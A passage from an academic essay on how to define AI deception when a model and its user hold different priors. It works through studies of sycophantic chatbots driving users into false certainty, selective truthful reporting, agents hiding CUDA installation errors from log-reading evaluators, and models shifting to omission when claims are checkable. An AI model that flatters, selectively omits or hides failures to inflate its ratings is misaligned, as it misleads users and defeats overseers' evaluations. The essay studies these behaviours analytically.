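If 76% of the trials are positive, the user sees what they expected from a working treatment. The model expected 74% or 26%, and with unlimited data it cannot attribute the difference to chance, so it concludes that the trials are uninformative and returns to its prior. The user's and the model's final credences differ by at least 0.2 in every row. Before the trials, each is about 99% sure that it will learn the truth and that the other will not.

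Acemoglu and colleagues prove that examples like this exist close to every case in which people know the likelihoods. Even arbitrarily small doubt about the likelihoods can leave both people almost certain that they will never agree, though some forms of doubt do not prevent agreement. In one family of examples, people still come to agree if they consider large errors in their likelihoods extremely improbable, as under a normal distribution, but not if the probability they assign to errors falls more slowly as the errors get larger.

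Acemoglu and colleagues argue that more positive trials are not always better news, so a user who saw 90% positive trials could still learn nothing. Their example is inspectors who look for nuclear residue in a country suspected of having a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would be strong evidence, but residue in every building would suggest that the instruments were faulty. They also prove a weaker version of their result for people who never treat a higher share of positive results as worse news.

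The practical effect may be limited, because opinions can stay close for a long time before they separate. Still, a model could share all its data with a user and disagree with them indefinitely, even if neither hides anything.

### Persuading with an interpretation

If people can disagree about likelihoods, a speaker can change someone's mind without giving them new evidence. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study speakers who propose an interpretation, defined as a set of likelihoods, of facts the listener already knows. The listener adopts the proposed interpretation if, given their prior, it makes those facts more probable than their existing interpretation does.

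In their main example, an entrepreneur has had two failures followed by three successes. An investor who initially considers every success rate equally likely, and assumes that the rate never changes, predicts that the next company has a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the prediction to 80%. Even if the rate never actually changed, the investor finds this story convincing because it gives the record a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% for a constant rate.

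There is a limit on what such a speaker can achieve. No likelihood can exceed 1, so the listener's new credence in a claim cannot be more than their prior divided by the probability that their existing interpretation gives the facts. In the treatment example, this helps a speaker who wants to sell the treatment more than one who wants to warn against it:

- After a negative trial, the user is at 0.571 and plans to decline. Their own interpretation gave that result a probability of 0.35. If the model says the trial was too small to mean anything, and would have been negative half the time regardless, the probability rises to 0.5. The user accepts this story, goes back to 0.8 and takes the treatment.
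- After a positive trial, which the user gave a probability of 0.65, no interpretation can raise their credence in failure above 0.2/0.65, or 0.308. They stay at 0.692 or higher and take the treatment.

A negative trial surprises the user, so they welcome a story that explains it away. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that speakers do better when they can tailor a private message to each listener's prior, as a chatbot normally can.

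They assume that listeners cannot invent their own interpretations and that listeners do not allow for the speaker's bias, though they report that the main results are similar when they relax their assumptions about naive listeners. Experiments provide some support. According to the survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), Kai Barron and Tilman Fries found that an adviser's interpretations of ten data points changed people's predictions even when people knew that the adviser gained from misleading them. In a similar experiment by Chad Kendall and Constantin Charles, the interpretations came with instructions about what to choose, and the instructions alone had much the same effect.

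### Persuading someone with a mistaken causal model

In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) consider a speaker who cannot falsify data but can choose which variables to mention. The listener sees accurate statistics for those variables and has to work out what causes what.

Suppose an MBA has no effect on earnings. Ability and social skills make people more likely to get an MBA and also raise their earnings, so people with MBAs earn more anyway. An employee suspects that this is because high earners choose to get MBAs. A business school then draws attention to work experience, which also raises earnings. Across all employees, experience is unrelated to having an MBA, but among people with similar earnings the two are correlated. If earnings led people to get MBAs, experience and MBAs would be correlated across all employees. The only causal model of these three variables that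 fits has experience and MBAs both raising earnings, so the employee reasons carefully from true statistics to the false conclusion that an MBA raises earnings.

The employer would find it much harder to correct this. Mentioning ability is not enough, because MBAs and earnings remain correlated among people of equal ability. To show that MBAs have no effect, the employer must identify every common cause, and there could be any number of them.

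In this example the school replaced one mistaken causal model with another. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that a speaker can never refute a model whose only fault is that it leaves things out. But a mistake in one part of a model can make a correct part vulnerable. Suppose a listener rightly thinks an illness leads people to take a supplement, but wrongly thinks a poor diet causes the illness, when the illness actually worsens people's diets. A speaker can use data on food prices to refute the claim about diet. A naive listener who has lost their old model may then accept a new one in which the supplement causes the illness. A sophisticated listener accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every alternative, so they cannot be persuaded to reverse a true causal direction in this way.

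Even the sophisticated listener considers only causal models of the variables that the speaker has mentioned. A listener who allowed for hidden common causes would learn from the school's data that earnings do not lead to MBAs, but would not conclude that MBAs raise earnings.

### Whether a selective interpretation deceives

If the model tells the user that a trial was too small to be informative, but believes it was large enough, it is lying about how the evidence came about, whether or not it shares a prior with the user. If the model sincerely thinks the trial was uninformative, it and the user just disagree.

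An interpretation that is true but incomplete is a harder case. Suppose the user has seen one positive and one negative trial, which cancel out and leave them at 0.8. The model points out that the negative trial had only 20 patients, but doesn't mention that the positive trial also had only 20. The user disregards the negative trial and moves to 0.923. If they had known the size of both trials, they would have treated the trials alike and stayed at 0.8.

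We can reach this verdict without agreed likelihoods, because the model left out a fact and we can ask what the user would have concluded from it using their own likelihoods. The traditional definition also applies if the model expected the user to assume that the positive trial was larger. But if both sides know all the facts about the trials, and the model mentions only the considerations that favour its preferred interpretation, there is no missing fact to supply and no agreed interpretation against which to measure the user's credence. We can still ask whether the model believes what it says. Requiring complete explanations instead would be a mistake, since the employer in the MBA example might never finish giving one.

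### A sycophantic chatbot and a Bayesian user

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and validate their opinions. It arises partly because chatbots are trained on people's ratings, and people rate agreement highly. Journalists and support groups have described users who, during long conversations with chatbots, became certain of outlandish ideas, such as that they had made a great mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

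Their user is unsure about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 0.5. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their credence in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. If it is being sycophantic, it makes whichever claim most supports the opinion that the user just stated, true or not.
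4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot and the user agree on how likely the facts are in each state. They differ over how the chatbot chooses what to say, because the user assumes that it is always impartial. The user therefore multiplies their odds by 1.5 in favor of whichever side each report supports. After one supportive reply, the user's confidence is 0.6, which makes them more likely to state the same opinion again and hear more support for it. They reach 99% confidence after hearing 12 more reports for one side than for the other.

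Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often users became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the users reached that confidence. An earlier study they cite put the sycophancy of leading models at 50% to 70%. A chatbot that made up facts at random also misled some users, but fewer, because its inventions did not depend on the user's opinion.

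### True facts and suspicious users

A natural remedy is to stop the chatbot from saying anything false, so that it can only choose between the two facts it has drawn. This reduced the number of deluded users but did not eliminate them. Even at 10% sycophancy, significantly more users became deluded than with an impartial chatbot.

An impartial chatbot reports a fact supporting the falsehood 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the falsehood, which is 64% of the time. So if the user keeps stating the falsehood and the chatbot is sycophantic in more than about 42% of rounds, most of the true facts the user hears will support the falsehood.

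The other remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues gave their user a correct description of the sycophantic strategy, but not of how often the chatbot used it. The user initially considered every frequency equally likely and learned about it during the conversation. Such a user gives less weight to agreement and more to disagreement. If they were sure that a chatbot was truthful but always sycophantic, they would read its reports as follows:

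| Reported fact | Likelihood ratio for a trusting user | Likelihood ratio for a user who knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the user's opinion | 1.5 | 1.31 |
| Contradicts the user's opinion | 1.5 | 2.25 |

A contradiction counts for more because it implies that the chatbot had no supportive fact to report.

Warnings made delusion much rarer at every level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent facts, delusion among warned users was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot if 10% to 50% of rounds were sycophantic. Above 50%, users noticed the sycophancy and stopped listening. When the chatbot was truthful, delusion was significantly more common from 20% upward. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more effectively than the one that could invent facts, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

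The paper's title makes the result sound more surprising than it is. If a Bayesian starts at 50% confidence in a claim and has the right likelihoods, the chance that they ever become 99% confident of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. For the warned users, this limit applies to the average over all frequencies of sycophancy, because they start by treating every frequency as equally likely. So the high rates of delusion come from users who reason perfectly from a false assumption about how the chatbot selects its messages. But Chandra and colleagues are right that low rates matter too, because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

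Developers should expect a ban on false statements to change a model's tactics. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models negotiate insurance claims, job applications and used-car listings. The models switched between fabrication, exaggeration and omission depending on which claims the other side could check.

### Experiments with people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their current guess and how confident they were, and the chatbot showed them another sequence. The chatbots all used GPT-5.1 but had different instructions.

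| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8, 10, 12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm their guess. That sequence is a genuine example of the true rule, but it could not show them their mistake. The ordinary chatbot did about as badly. The task was short and had nothing at stake, and more people dropped out of the random condition than the others, so the size of the effect may not carry over to beliefs that people care about.

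As Batista and Griffiths report, Steve Rathje and others found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people rated those chatbots more highly. Myra Cheng and others found that sycophancy made people surer that they were right in personal conflicts and less willing to make peace.

Real conversations also contain flattery, which Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Suspicion does not always protect people, because some users who notice sycophancy become sceptical but others decide that they like it.

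### Which definitions count the chatbot as deceptive

Suppose the user states the falsehood, and the chatbot has drawn one fact on each side. The main definitions then give these verdicts:

| Definition | Chatbot that invents support | Chatbot that reports only the supportive fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's, with the disputed claim as the state | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Sobel's, with the two facts as the state | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
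| Traditional definition | Deceptive about the facts | Deceptive only if it disbelieves the user's opinion |
| Listener standard, given both facts | Violated | Violated |

The chatbot that invents support is an easy case because it has access to what it has drawn and gives the user a false belief about it. The definitions classify the truthful chatbot differently. Treating the evidence as the state worked well when the model lied about a trial, but it works less well here because the user's belief about the reported fact is true and they are not falsely certain about the other fact.

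The traditional definition depends on what the chatbot believes. In each round, the chatbot aims to support whatever opinion the user states, and it might have no view about which opinion is correct. If it kept track of every fact it drew, it would have seen 200 facts after 100 rounds and would almost certainly know the truth. The speaker standard would then count its support for the falsehood as deceptive too. The survey *AI Deception* could reach the same verdict even if the chatbot did not know the truth, because it judges long interactions by the truth.

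The listener standard gives the most convincing reason to object to the selective report. A user who starts at 0.5 and sees both facts would stay at 0.5, but the report moves them to 0.6. We can calculate this without knowing which opinion is true or what the chatbot thinks. However, the user and the chatbot must agree on what counts as a fact, and a real chatbot has far more than two facts to choose from.

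Predictable changes of belief are a less reliable sign. In Batista and Griffiths' mathematical analysis, the chatbot generates evidence as if the user's stated hypothesis were true, and the user states each hypothesis with a probability equal to their credence in it. The user's credences then do not change on average, so this chatbot passes the test that uses the listener's own probabilities. But over a long conversation about one hypothesis, the user becomes increasingly confident of it.

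### Reasoning fewer steps than the speaker

Chandra and colleagues arrange their chatbots and users in a *cognitive hierarchy*, in which each one reasons about the one below. The impartial chatbot is at the bottom and does not consider the user. The trusting user is one level up and expects an impartial chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot comes next and chooses messages to suit the trusting user. The warned user is at the top and expects a sycophantic chatbot.

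A speaker could go further and exploit the warned user's suspicion to mislead them more than a trusting user. Suppose the user states the truth and is sure that the chatbot is truthful but always sycophantic. The chatbot has one fact supporting each side and reports the one that supports the falsehood. The user reasons that a sycophant would have agreed if it could, so both facts must support the falsehood. Their credence in the falsehood rises from 0.5 to 0.692, whereas a trusting user's would rise only to 0.6.

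Like Mary in her answer about Valentino, the speaker misleads with the truth. Sobel's definition correctly counts this as deception, even with the two facts as the state, because the user is now certain of the wrong pair. But the same report to a trusting user would not be deceptive by that definition, so an investigator has to find out how many steps ahead the user is thinking.

The listener cannot solve the problem by trying harder at the same depth of reasoning. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, explain that an agent in these models can represent only agents who reason less deeply than it does. When it meets a deeper one, it attributes that agent's behaviour to a simpler agent, and Bayes' rule can make it confident of the wrong explanation.

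In their solution, the listener checks whether the speaker's behaviour fits any explanation the listener can think of. If it does not, the listener stops relying on their beliefs about the speaker and acts defensively, for instance by leaving the game. In two simulated games, this reduced exploitation and made the outcomes more equal, but a listener who is too sensitive will see deception where there is none.

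A user could run such a check on a chatbot by stating opposite opinions in separate conversations. In Chandra and colleagues' set-up, an impartial chatbot supports the true opinion 60% of the time and the false one 40% of the time, which adds up to 100%. A truthful chatbot that is always sycophantic supports them 84% and 64% of the time, which adds up to 148%. The user does not need to know which opinion is true or why the chatbot behaves as it does. A chatbot that anticipated the check could disagree just often enough to pass, but it would have to flatter the user less.

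## Deception measured by the listener's loss

Sycophancy matters most when people act on what a chatbot tells them. Some researchers therefore measure deception by how much worse off the listener is for having listened. This suits machine learning, because a loss is a number that training can reduce. But if the chatbot gives advice about a treatment and nobody knows whether the treatment works, someone has to estimate the loss, and a user and a model with different priors can disagree about whether the listener lost anything.

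### Regret

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, use the example of Sam, who is selling a house to Luca. Luca has some prior beliefs about the house, hears what Sam says, and updates using a possibly mistaken model of how Sam chooses what to say. Luca then makes whichever choice looks best, such as signing up for a viewing. Sam's deceptiveness is Luca's *regret*:

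regret = reward from acting on the prior − reward after the exchange

Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would make Sam deceptive for helping. The text says that deception reduces the listener's reward, so the order above must be the intended one.)

The reward can be success at the task, such as getting a suitable house, or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues prefer measuring the listener's loss to checking whether each statement is true, partly because a false statement can bring some listeners closer to the truth or lead them to a better choice. Their definition does not count such a statement as deceptive.

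They tested the definition on 50 people, who each rated the deceptiveness of ten exchanges in each of three situations. The table shows how well different measures correlated with the ratings:

| | House sale | Nutrition advice | Small talk between colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret about the task | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Regret about beliefs | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Both combined | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
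| GPT-4's own ratings | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The combined measure predicted the ratings best, but its weights were fitted to those ratings by regression, so it had to match them at least as well as each of its parts. In the nutrition scenario, it explained only about 14% of the variation in ratings. Regret about beliefs predicted the ratings better than regret about the task in every scenario, which suggests that people were mostly judging whether the listener had been misled, not how much the listener lost as a result.

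Using the prior as the baseline also misses some lies. Suppose the trial of the treatment was negative, but the model reports that it was positive. The user takes the treatment, as they would have if the model had said nothing, so their regret about the task is zero. But the lie kept them from learning the true result, which would have changed their mind.

Alon and colleagues avoid this by comparing the victim's choice with the choice of someone who reasons deeply enough to see through the deception. A user who saw through the false report would know that the trial was negative and would decline the treatment. By that user's credence of 0.571, taking it has an expected value of −0.286, so the lie causes a loss.

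### Conversations between language models

A later paper by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), studied conversations between older models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1. One model played a role such as a house seller or a charity worker, and the other played a trusting listener. After each turn, a language model estimated the listener's beliefs about a short list of facts.

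The name "deceptive regret" is unchanged, but it now refers to the average size of the changes in the listener's beliefs, whatever their direction. A speaker who corrects a badly misinformed listener can therefore score as high as one who misleads a well-informed listener. Abdulhai and colleagues recognise this and propose a measure called *belief misalignment*, which is the increase in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth over the whole conversation, divided by the number of turns the speaker took.

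Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with the new version of regret, and 0.67 with a count of the statements that a language model judged deceptive. The difference between the first two correlations is small for so few dialogues.

One of their examples again shows the difficulty of starting from the prior. A charity worker tells a donor about a planned community kitchen, but never mentions that the charity has yet to help 100 children or that it lacks the staff the donor imagines. The researchers call this deception by omission, and the conversation gets a high score of 0.25. However, the recorded beliefs show that the donor already had both misconceptions before the conversation, so neither contributed to the score. The score came from two other facts. One was the kitchen itself, which the donor no longer believed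 in by the last reading, although the worker had talked about little else. A measure of this kind cannot detect an omission that leaves an existing false belief in place.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce belief misalignment. Its misalignment score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The researchers could train it this way because they had decided in advance which facts about each house were true.

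They left out cases where one fact is evidence for another. A seller might truthfully tell a buyer who cares about bedrooms that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer might wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. Or the seller might falsely say that a small house is big, and the buyer might correctly infer that it has many bedrooms. A model trained only to avoid causing losses would learn to avoid the true statement and make the false one.

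### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers usually cannot measure a listener's loss directly, so they rely on people's ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of a model's attempts at a task, a program infers a reward from their choices, and training adjusts the model to earn more of that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the people see only part of what the model did.

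Their evaluator has a *belief function*, which takes what the evaluator sees and assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. The evaluator judges an attempt by its apparent value, which is its expected value under those probabilities. The difference between the apparent value and the actual value is an *overestimation error* if the apparent value is higher and an *underestimation error* if it is lower. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are averages over every course of events it might lead to.

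Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy, which is normally the policy with the highest actual value:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower actual value. An example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

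They prove that at least one of these occurs whenever training selects a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. For any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals the apparent value minus the actual value. This difference is larger for the selected policy than for the best one, because the selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower actual value. It must therefore have more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both.

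### Hiding an error message

In the main example, an AI agent has to install graphics card drivers and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, while a failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the failure. Suppose CUDA has a 50% chance of installing correctly.

After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. If the agent uses this command and CUDA fails, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see this log.

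| | Actual value | Apparent value if suspicion is 0.5 | Apparent value if suspicion is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training selects the agent that hides errors if suspicion is 0.5 and the honest one if it is 0.9. The switch happens when suspicion is 5/6, or in general 5/(5 + *r*), where *r* is the extra penalty for hiding a failure.

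Whether hiding errors counts as deceptive inflation changes at the same point. The agent that hides errors behaves identically in both columns, and the evaluator overestimates it in both, by 1.5 and 0.3. But when the evaluator's suspicion is 0.9, hiding errors no longer makes the agent look better than the honest one, so it no longer counts.

A Bayesian evaluator's suspicion depends on their prior about how agents behave. Every agent that stops would produce the ambiguous log, and so would half of the agents that hide errors. For the evaluator's suspicion to reach 5/6, they must initially think that an agent is ten times as likely to hide errors as to stop, and few evaluators would start with that prior.

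Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly, so the agent should stop. With a suspicion of 0.9, stopping still appears to be worth −4.4, because it could be a hidden failure. A normal CUDA install has an actual and apparent value of −2.5, so training selects it. This is overjustification, because the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail just to show that it has nothing to hide. The verdict depends on the 10% figure, which people could dispute. An auditor who thought CUDA had more than a one-in-three chance of working would say the agent was right to try.

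In another of their examples, the agent's task is to install Python and then NumPy, a mathematical library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. An evaluator who trusts the agent assumes silence means success, so training selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy. A distrustful evaluator assumes silence means the agent did not try, so training selects one that prints a long log the evaluator does not want.

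If the evaluator knows the agent's policy and the true probabilities, and updates by Bayes' rule, then apparent and actual value are equal. The problem therefore comes from evaluators' mistaken beliefs about what the agent does. Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's beliefs into training. In three of four simulated settings, this produced the best policy where ordinary training had not. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to identify what the evaluator valued. The method also requires the developer to know the evaluator's belief function, which can vary from person to person.

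### The expected harm of a lie about the trial

In the treatment example, suppose the trial was positive but the model reports that it was negative. The user's credence falls to 0.571 and they decline the treatment. They would have taken it after a truthful report or no report, so with either baseline, the expected harm of the lie is the expected value of the treatment they gave up.

Taking the treatment has an expected value of −0.714 at the model's credence of 0.429, so the lie spares the user an expected loss. Its expected value is 0.769 at the credence of 0.923 that the user would have had after a truthful report, so the lie deprives them of an expected gain. Whether the lie harms the user therefore depends on which credence is used.

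For a prior *q* that the treatment works, a positive trial gives a posterior of 3*q*/(1 + 2*q*), and the expected harm of the lie is

(5*q* − 2)/(1 + 2*q*)

| Prior that the treatment works | Expected harm of the lie |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.714 |
| 0.3 | −0.313 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.769 |

The sign changes when the model's prior is 0.4, because a positive trial raises that prior to 2/3, where taking and declining are equally good. A model with a lower prior expects the lie to help, so a definition based on the model's expectations does not count it as deceptive. If the model's prior is between 0.4 and about 0.5, the lie brings the user's credence closer to the model's own, but the model expects the lie to do harm.

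This conflict could not arise if the user and the model shared a prior and the user had no private information. A truthful report would then lead the user to whatever choice was best according to the model's own credence, and a lie could not improve on that.

*Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) considers similar lies in the signals that automated cars display to other road users. It calculates the effect of giving a human driver a false impression of what an automated car will do at a junction. In dangerous encounters where this worked, the average time gap between the two vehicles rose from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds in one situation and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds in another. These signals would not count as deceptive under a definition based on the driver's loss, though the paper calls them deceptive. The driver would presumably agree that a wider gap is better, whereas the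 user in the treatment example disagrees with the model about what is good for them.

Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation leaves out agents that tell the evaluator what happened, but we can extend it by treating the model's report as what the evaluator sees. Suppose the user rates the model's advice before learning whether the treatment works. Their rating is the value they expect from their choice, which is 0.769 after hearing of a positive trial and 0 after hearing of a negative one.

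By the user's prior, the best policy is to report every trial truthfully. A model that always claims a positive result gets higher ratings, and the user overestimates its advice more, so this is deceptive inflation. That seems right. But by the model's prior, the best policy is to report a negative trial every time, because the user then always declines:

| Calculated with the model's prior | Actual value | Apparent value | Average overestimation |
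|---|---|---|---|
| Always report a negative trial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report every trial truthfully | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Truthful reporting has a higher apparent value and a higher overestimation error than the reference policy, so it counts as deceptive inflation. The definition works well for the log because the agent and the evaluator agree on the value and probability of each outcome, and only the agent's actions are in doubt. It fails here because choosing the reference policy means deciding whose prior is right.

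### Scoring the loss at the actual state

One could reply that neither party's expectations matter, since the treatment either works or does not. The regret definition already excludes these expectations by using the listener's reward in the actual state. The lie about the positive trial then lowers the user's reward by 1 if the treatment works and raises it by 2 if it fails.

This reply has the same problem that Sobel's definition had when the speaker did not know the state. It counts honest advice as deception when the advice turns out badly. If the model truthfully reports a negative trial and the user declines a treatment that would have worked, the user loses 1 from the exchange, so the model counts as having deceived them. A model that always told the truth would deceive the user in this way in 20% of trials according to the user's prior, and in 5% according to the model's. A model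 that lied about a positive trial would not count as deceptive if the treatment did not work.

Averaging over many cases removes the effect of luck. Imagine 1,000 treatments, each with one trial and one user like ours. If 200 of the treatments work, there will be about 350 positive trials, 150 for treatments that work and 200 for treatments that fail. Users who are told the true results take all 350 treatments and lose 250 in total. A model that lied by reporting every positive trial as negative would prevent that loss. If 800 of the treatments work, lying in the same way would leave users 500 worse off than telling them the truth.

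So the share of treatments that work replaces the prior, and the sign still changes at 0.4. This is an improvement in one respect, because people can measure the share. But if the share is low, the measure does not count inventing negative trials as deception, and a developer who trained a model on users' outcomes would be teaching it to invent them.

### Keeping harm out of the definition

Sobel treats harm as a consequence of deception, not part of its definition. In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (2023), he calls one belief more *damaging* than another if it leads the listener to a choice with a lower payoff in the actual state. He then looks for the kinds of listener for whom damage and deception coincide.

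Under his earlier definition, a message is deceptive if it mixes wrong beliefs into what another message would have produced. This definition fits listeners who have exactly one right action for each state. For them, a belief is deceptive relative to another exactly when it never leads to a better choice and sometimes leads to a worse one, however much each right action is worth.

In the earlier example, the treatment will in fact cure the patient. The first message leaves the patient with credences of 0.5 in a cure, 0.1 in a little help and 0.4 in no effect, while the second leaves credences of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The patient has to prepare for one of the three outcomes. If every correct preparation is worth 1, the patient prepares for a cure after the first message and for a little help after the second, so the second message is damaging. If the correct preparation is instead worth 1 for a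 cure, 0.5 for a little help and 2 for no effect, the patient prepares for no effect after the first message and for a cure after the second, so the second message is beneficial. Because the damage depends on the patient's priorities, the second message is not deceptive relative to the first.

Sobel uses a simpler test when the listener can only accept or reject a proposal. Under this test, a message is deceptive if it lowers the listener's credence in the correct choice. He concludes that the right definition depends on what we know about the listener's decision. A chatbot that talks to millions of people about all sorts of decisions will often lack this information.

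According to Sobel, the US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material impact on decisions. In one of his examples, Kellogg's advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who had no breakfast. The company had a study, but half of the children in it showed no improvement. Sobel separates the deception, a false impression of the cereal's benefits, from the damage, buying too much of it.

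We can apply the same separation to the treatment. The deception is the user's false belief about the trial. We can measure the damage by valuing the user's choice using the credence they would have had after a truthful report. The loss is then 0.769 for the lie about the positive trial, whatever the model's prior, and zero for an honest report of either result. This would be a reasonable way to rank lies by how serious they are for the listener.

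The listener's loss would not be a good way to decide whether there was a lie at all, because a lie may cause no loss until more evidence arrives. Consider a user whose prior is 0.9. A false report of a negative trial lowers their credence to 0.75, but they would still take the treatment, so the immediate loss is zero. If they then hear of a second trial, which really is negative, before they begin the treatment, their credence falls to 0.5 and they decline. If the model had told the truth about the first trial, their credence would have been 0.9 after the second, and they would have expected a gain of 0.7 from the treatment.

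Fehige and Wessels give a reason to count the lie as harmful even before then. In *Deception and the Desires That Speak Against It*, they argue that false beliefs can be part of a harm and not just a cause of it, because people want to avoid false beliefs for its own sake. This helps to justify using the accuracy of beliefs as a reward, and it would mean that every successful lie about the trial does some harm to a user who has this desire. But it does not fix a definition that relies on the model's expectations. The model expects its lie about the positive trial to reduce the user's loss by 0.714, so it would still conclude that the lie did them good unless the user's wish not to be wrong about the trial is worth more than that.

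## Definitions that do without a common prior

The model expects its lie about the positive trial to help the user, but the user would expect it to do harm if they knew the facts. To avoid choosing between their priors, we can judge the message only by its effect on the user's beliefs about the evidence, accept only verdicts that hold under every reasonable prior, or ask what the user would think if they knew how the model chooses its messages. We can also stop looking for a definition and have the user and the model talk until they agree.

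### Judging a message by the evidence

Let *e* be the evidence that the speaker has, W the disputed claim and P the listener's own probabilities. Under the listener standard, a message should leave the listener's credence in W at P(W | *e*), which is where they would have ended up by seeing *e* themselves. The distance between that figure and their actual credence measures how far the message misled them. If the user believes any report and infers nothing from silence, the distances are:

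| What the model does | Trial was positive | Trial was negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the result truthfully | 0 | 0 |
| Says nothing | 0.123 | 0.229 |
| Reports the opposite result | 0.352 | 0.352 |

Honest reports, unlike false ones, meet the standard. None of these figures depends on the model's prior or on whether the treatment works.

However, an honest speaker can fail this form of the standard. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the model would report a positive trial whatever the result. An honest report of a positive trial then raises the user's credence only to 0.848, which is 0.075 short of the target.

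The standard can also count a lie as non-deceptive. Suppose the model knows of two failed trials that the user has never heard of, and then sees the new positive one. Learning all three results would move the user's belief to 0.571. If the model mentions only the new trial and falsely says that it was negative, the user's belief also moves to 0.571. The distance is zero because the lie offsets the effect of omitting the failed trials.

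Both problems go away if we apply Sobel's definition with the speaker's evidence as the state, so that the standard concerns the listener's beliefs about the evidence instead of their credence in W. A report of one trial is then deceptive if another message would have left the listener more confident of the actual result. After the honest report, the distrustful user assigns a probability of 0.788 to the trial having been positive, higher than after silence or a false report, so the honest report is not deceptive. The false report of a negative trial is still deceptive, whatever the user's final credence in the treatment.

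Taken literally, this rule makes almost every omission deceptive, even leaving out the date of the trial. We could instead count an omission as deceptive only if the missing fact would have noticeably changed the listener's credence in W, given the listener's own likelihoods.

We would still have to decide what the model's evidence is, and a trained model's low credence may come from a prior, from information or from both. Suppose the model started at 0.8 like the user, and its training lowered its credence to 0.2. The verdict on an honest report that mentions only the new positive trial depends on how much of that training the model could have passed on:

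| What else the model could have told the user | User's credence with those facts and the new trial | User's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.923 | Take the treatment |
| One failed trial | 0.8 | Take the treatment |
| Two failed trials | 0.571 | Decline |
| Everything behind its low credence | 0.429 | Decline |

In the bottom two rows, the model has left out something that would have changed the user's decision. An investigator may be unable to tell which row applies, and the model may be unable to tell either. This is a serious problem for judging omissions, but much less of one for judging lies about identifiable facts, because the false report of a negative trial misrepresents the new trial in every row.

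### Verdicts that hold under every reasonable prior
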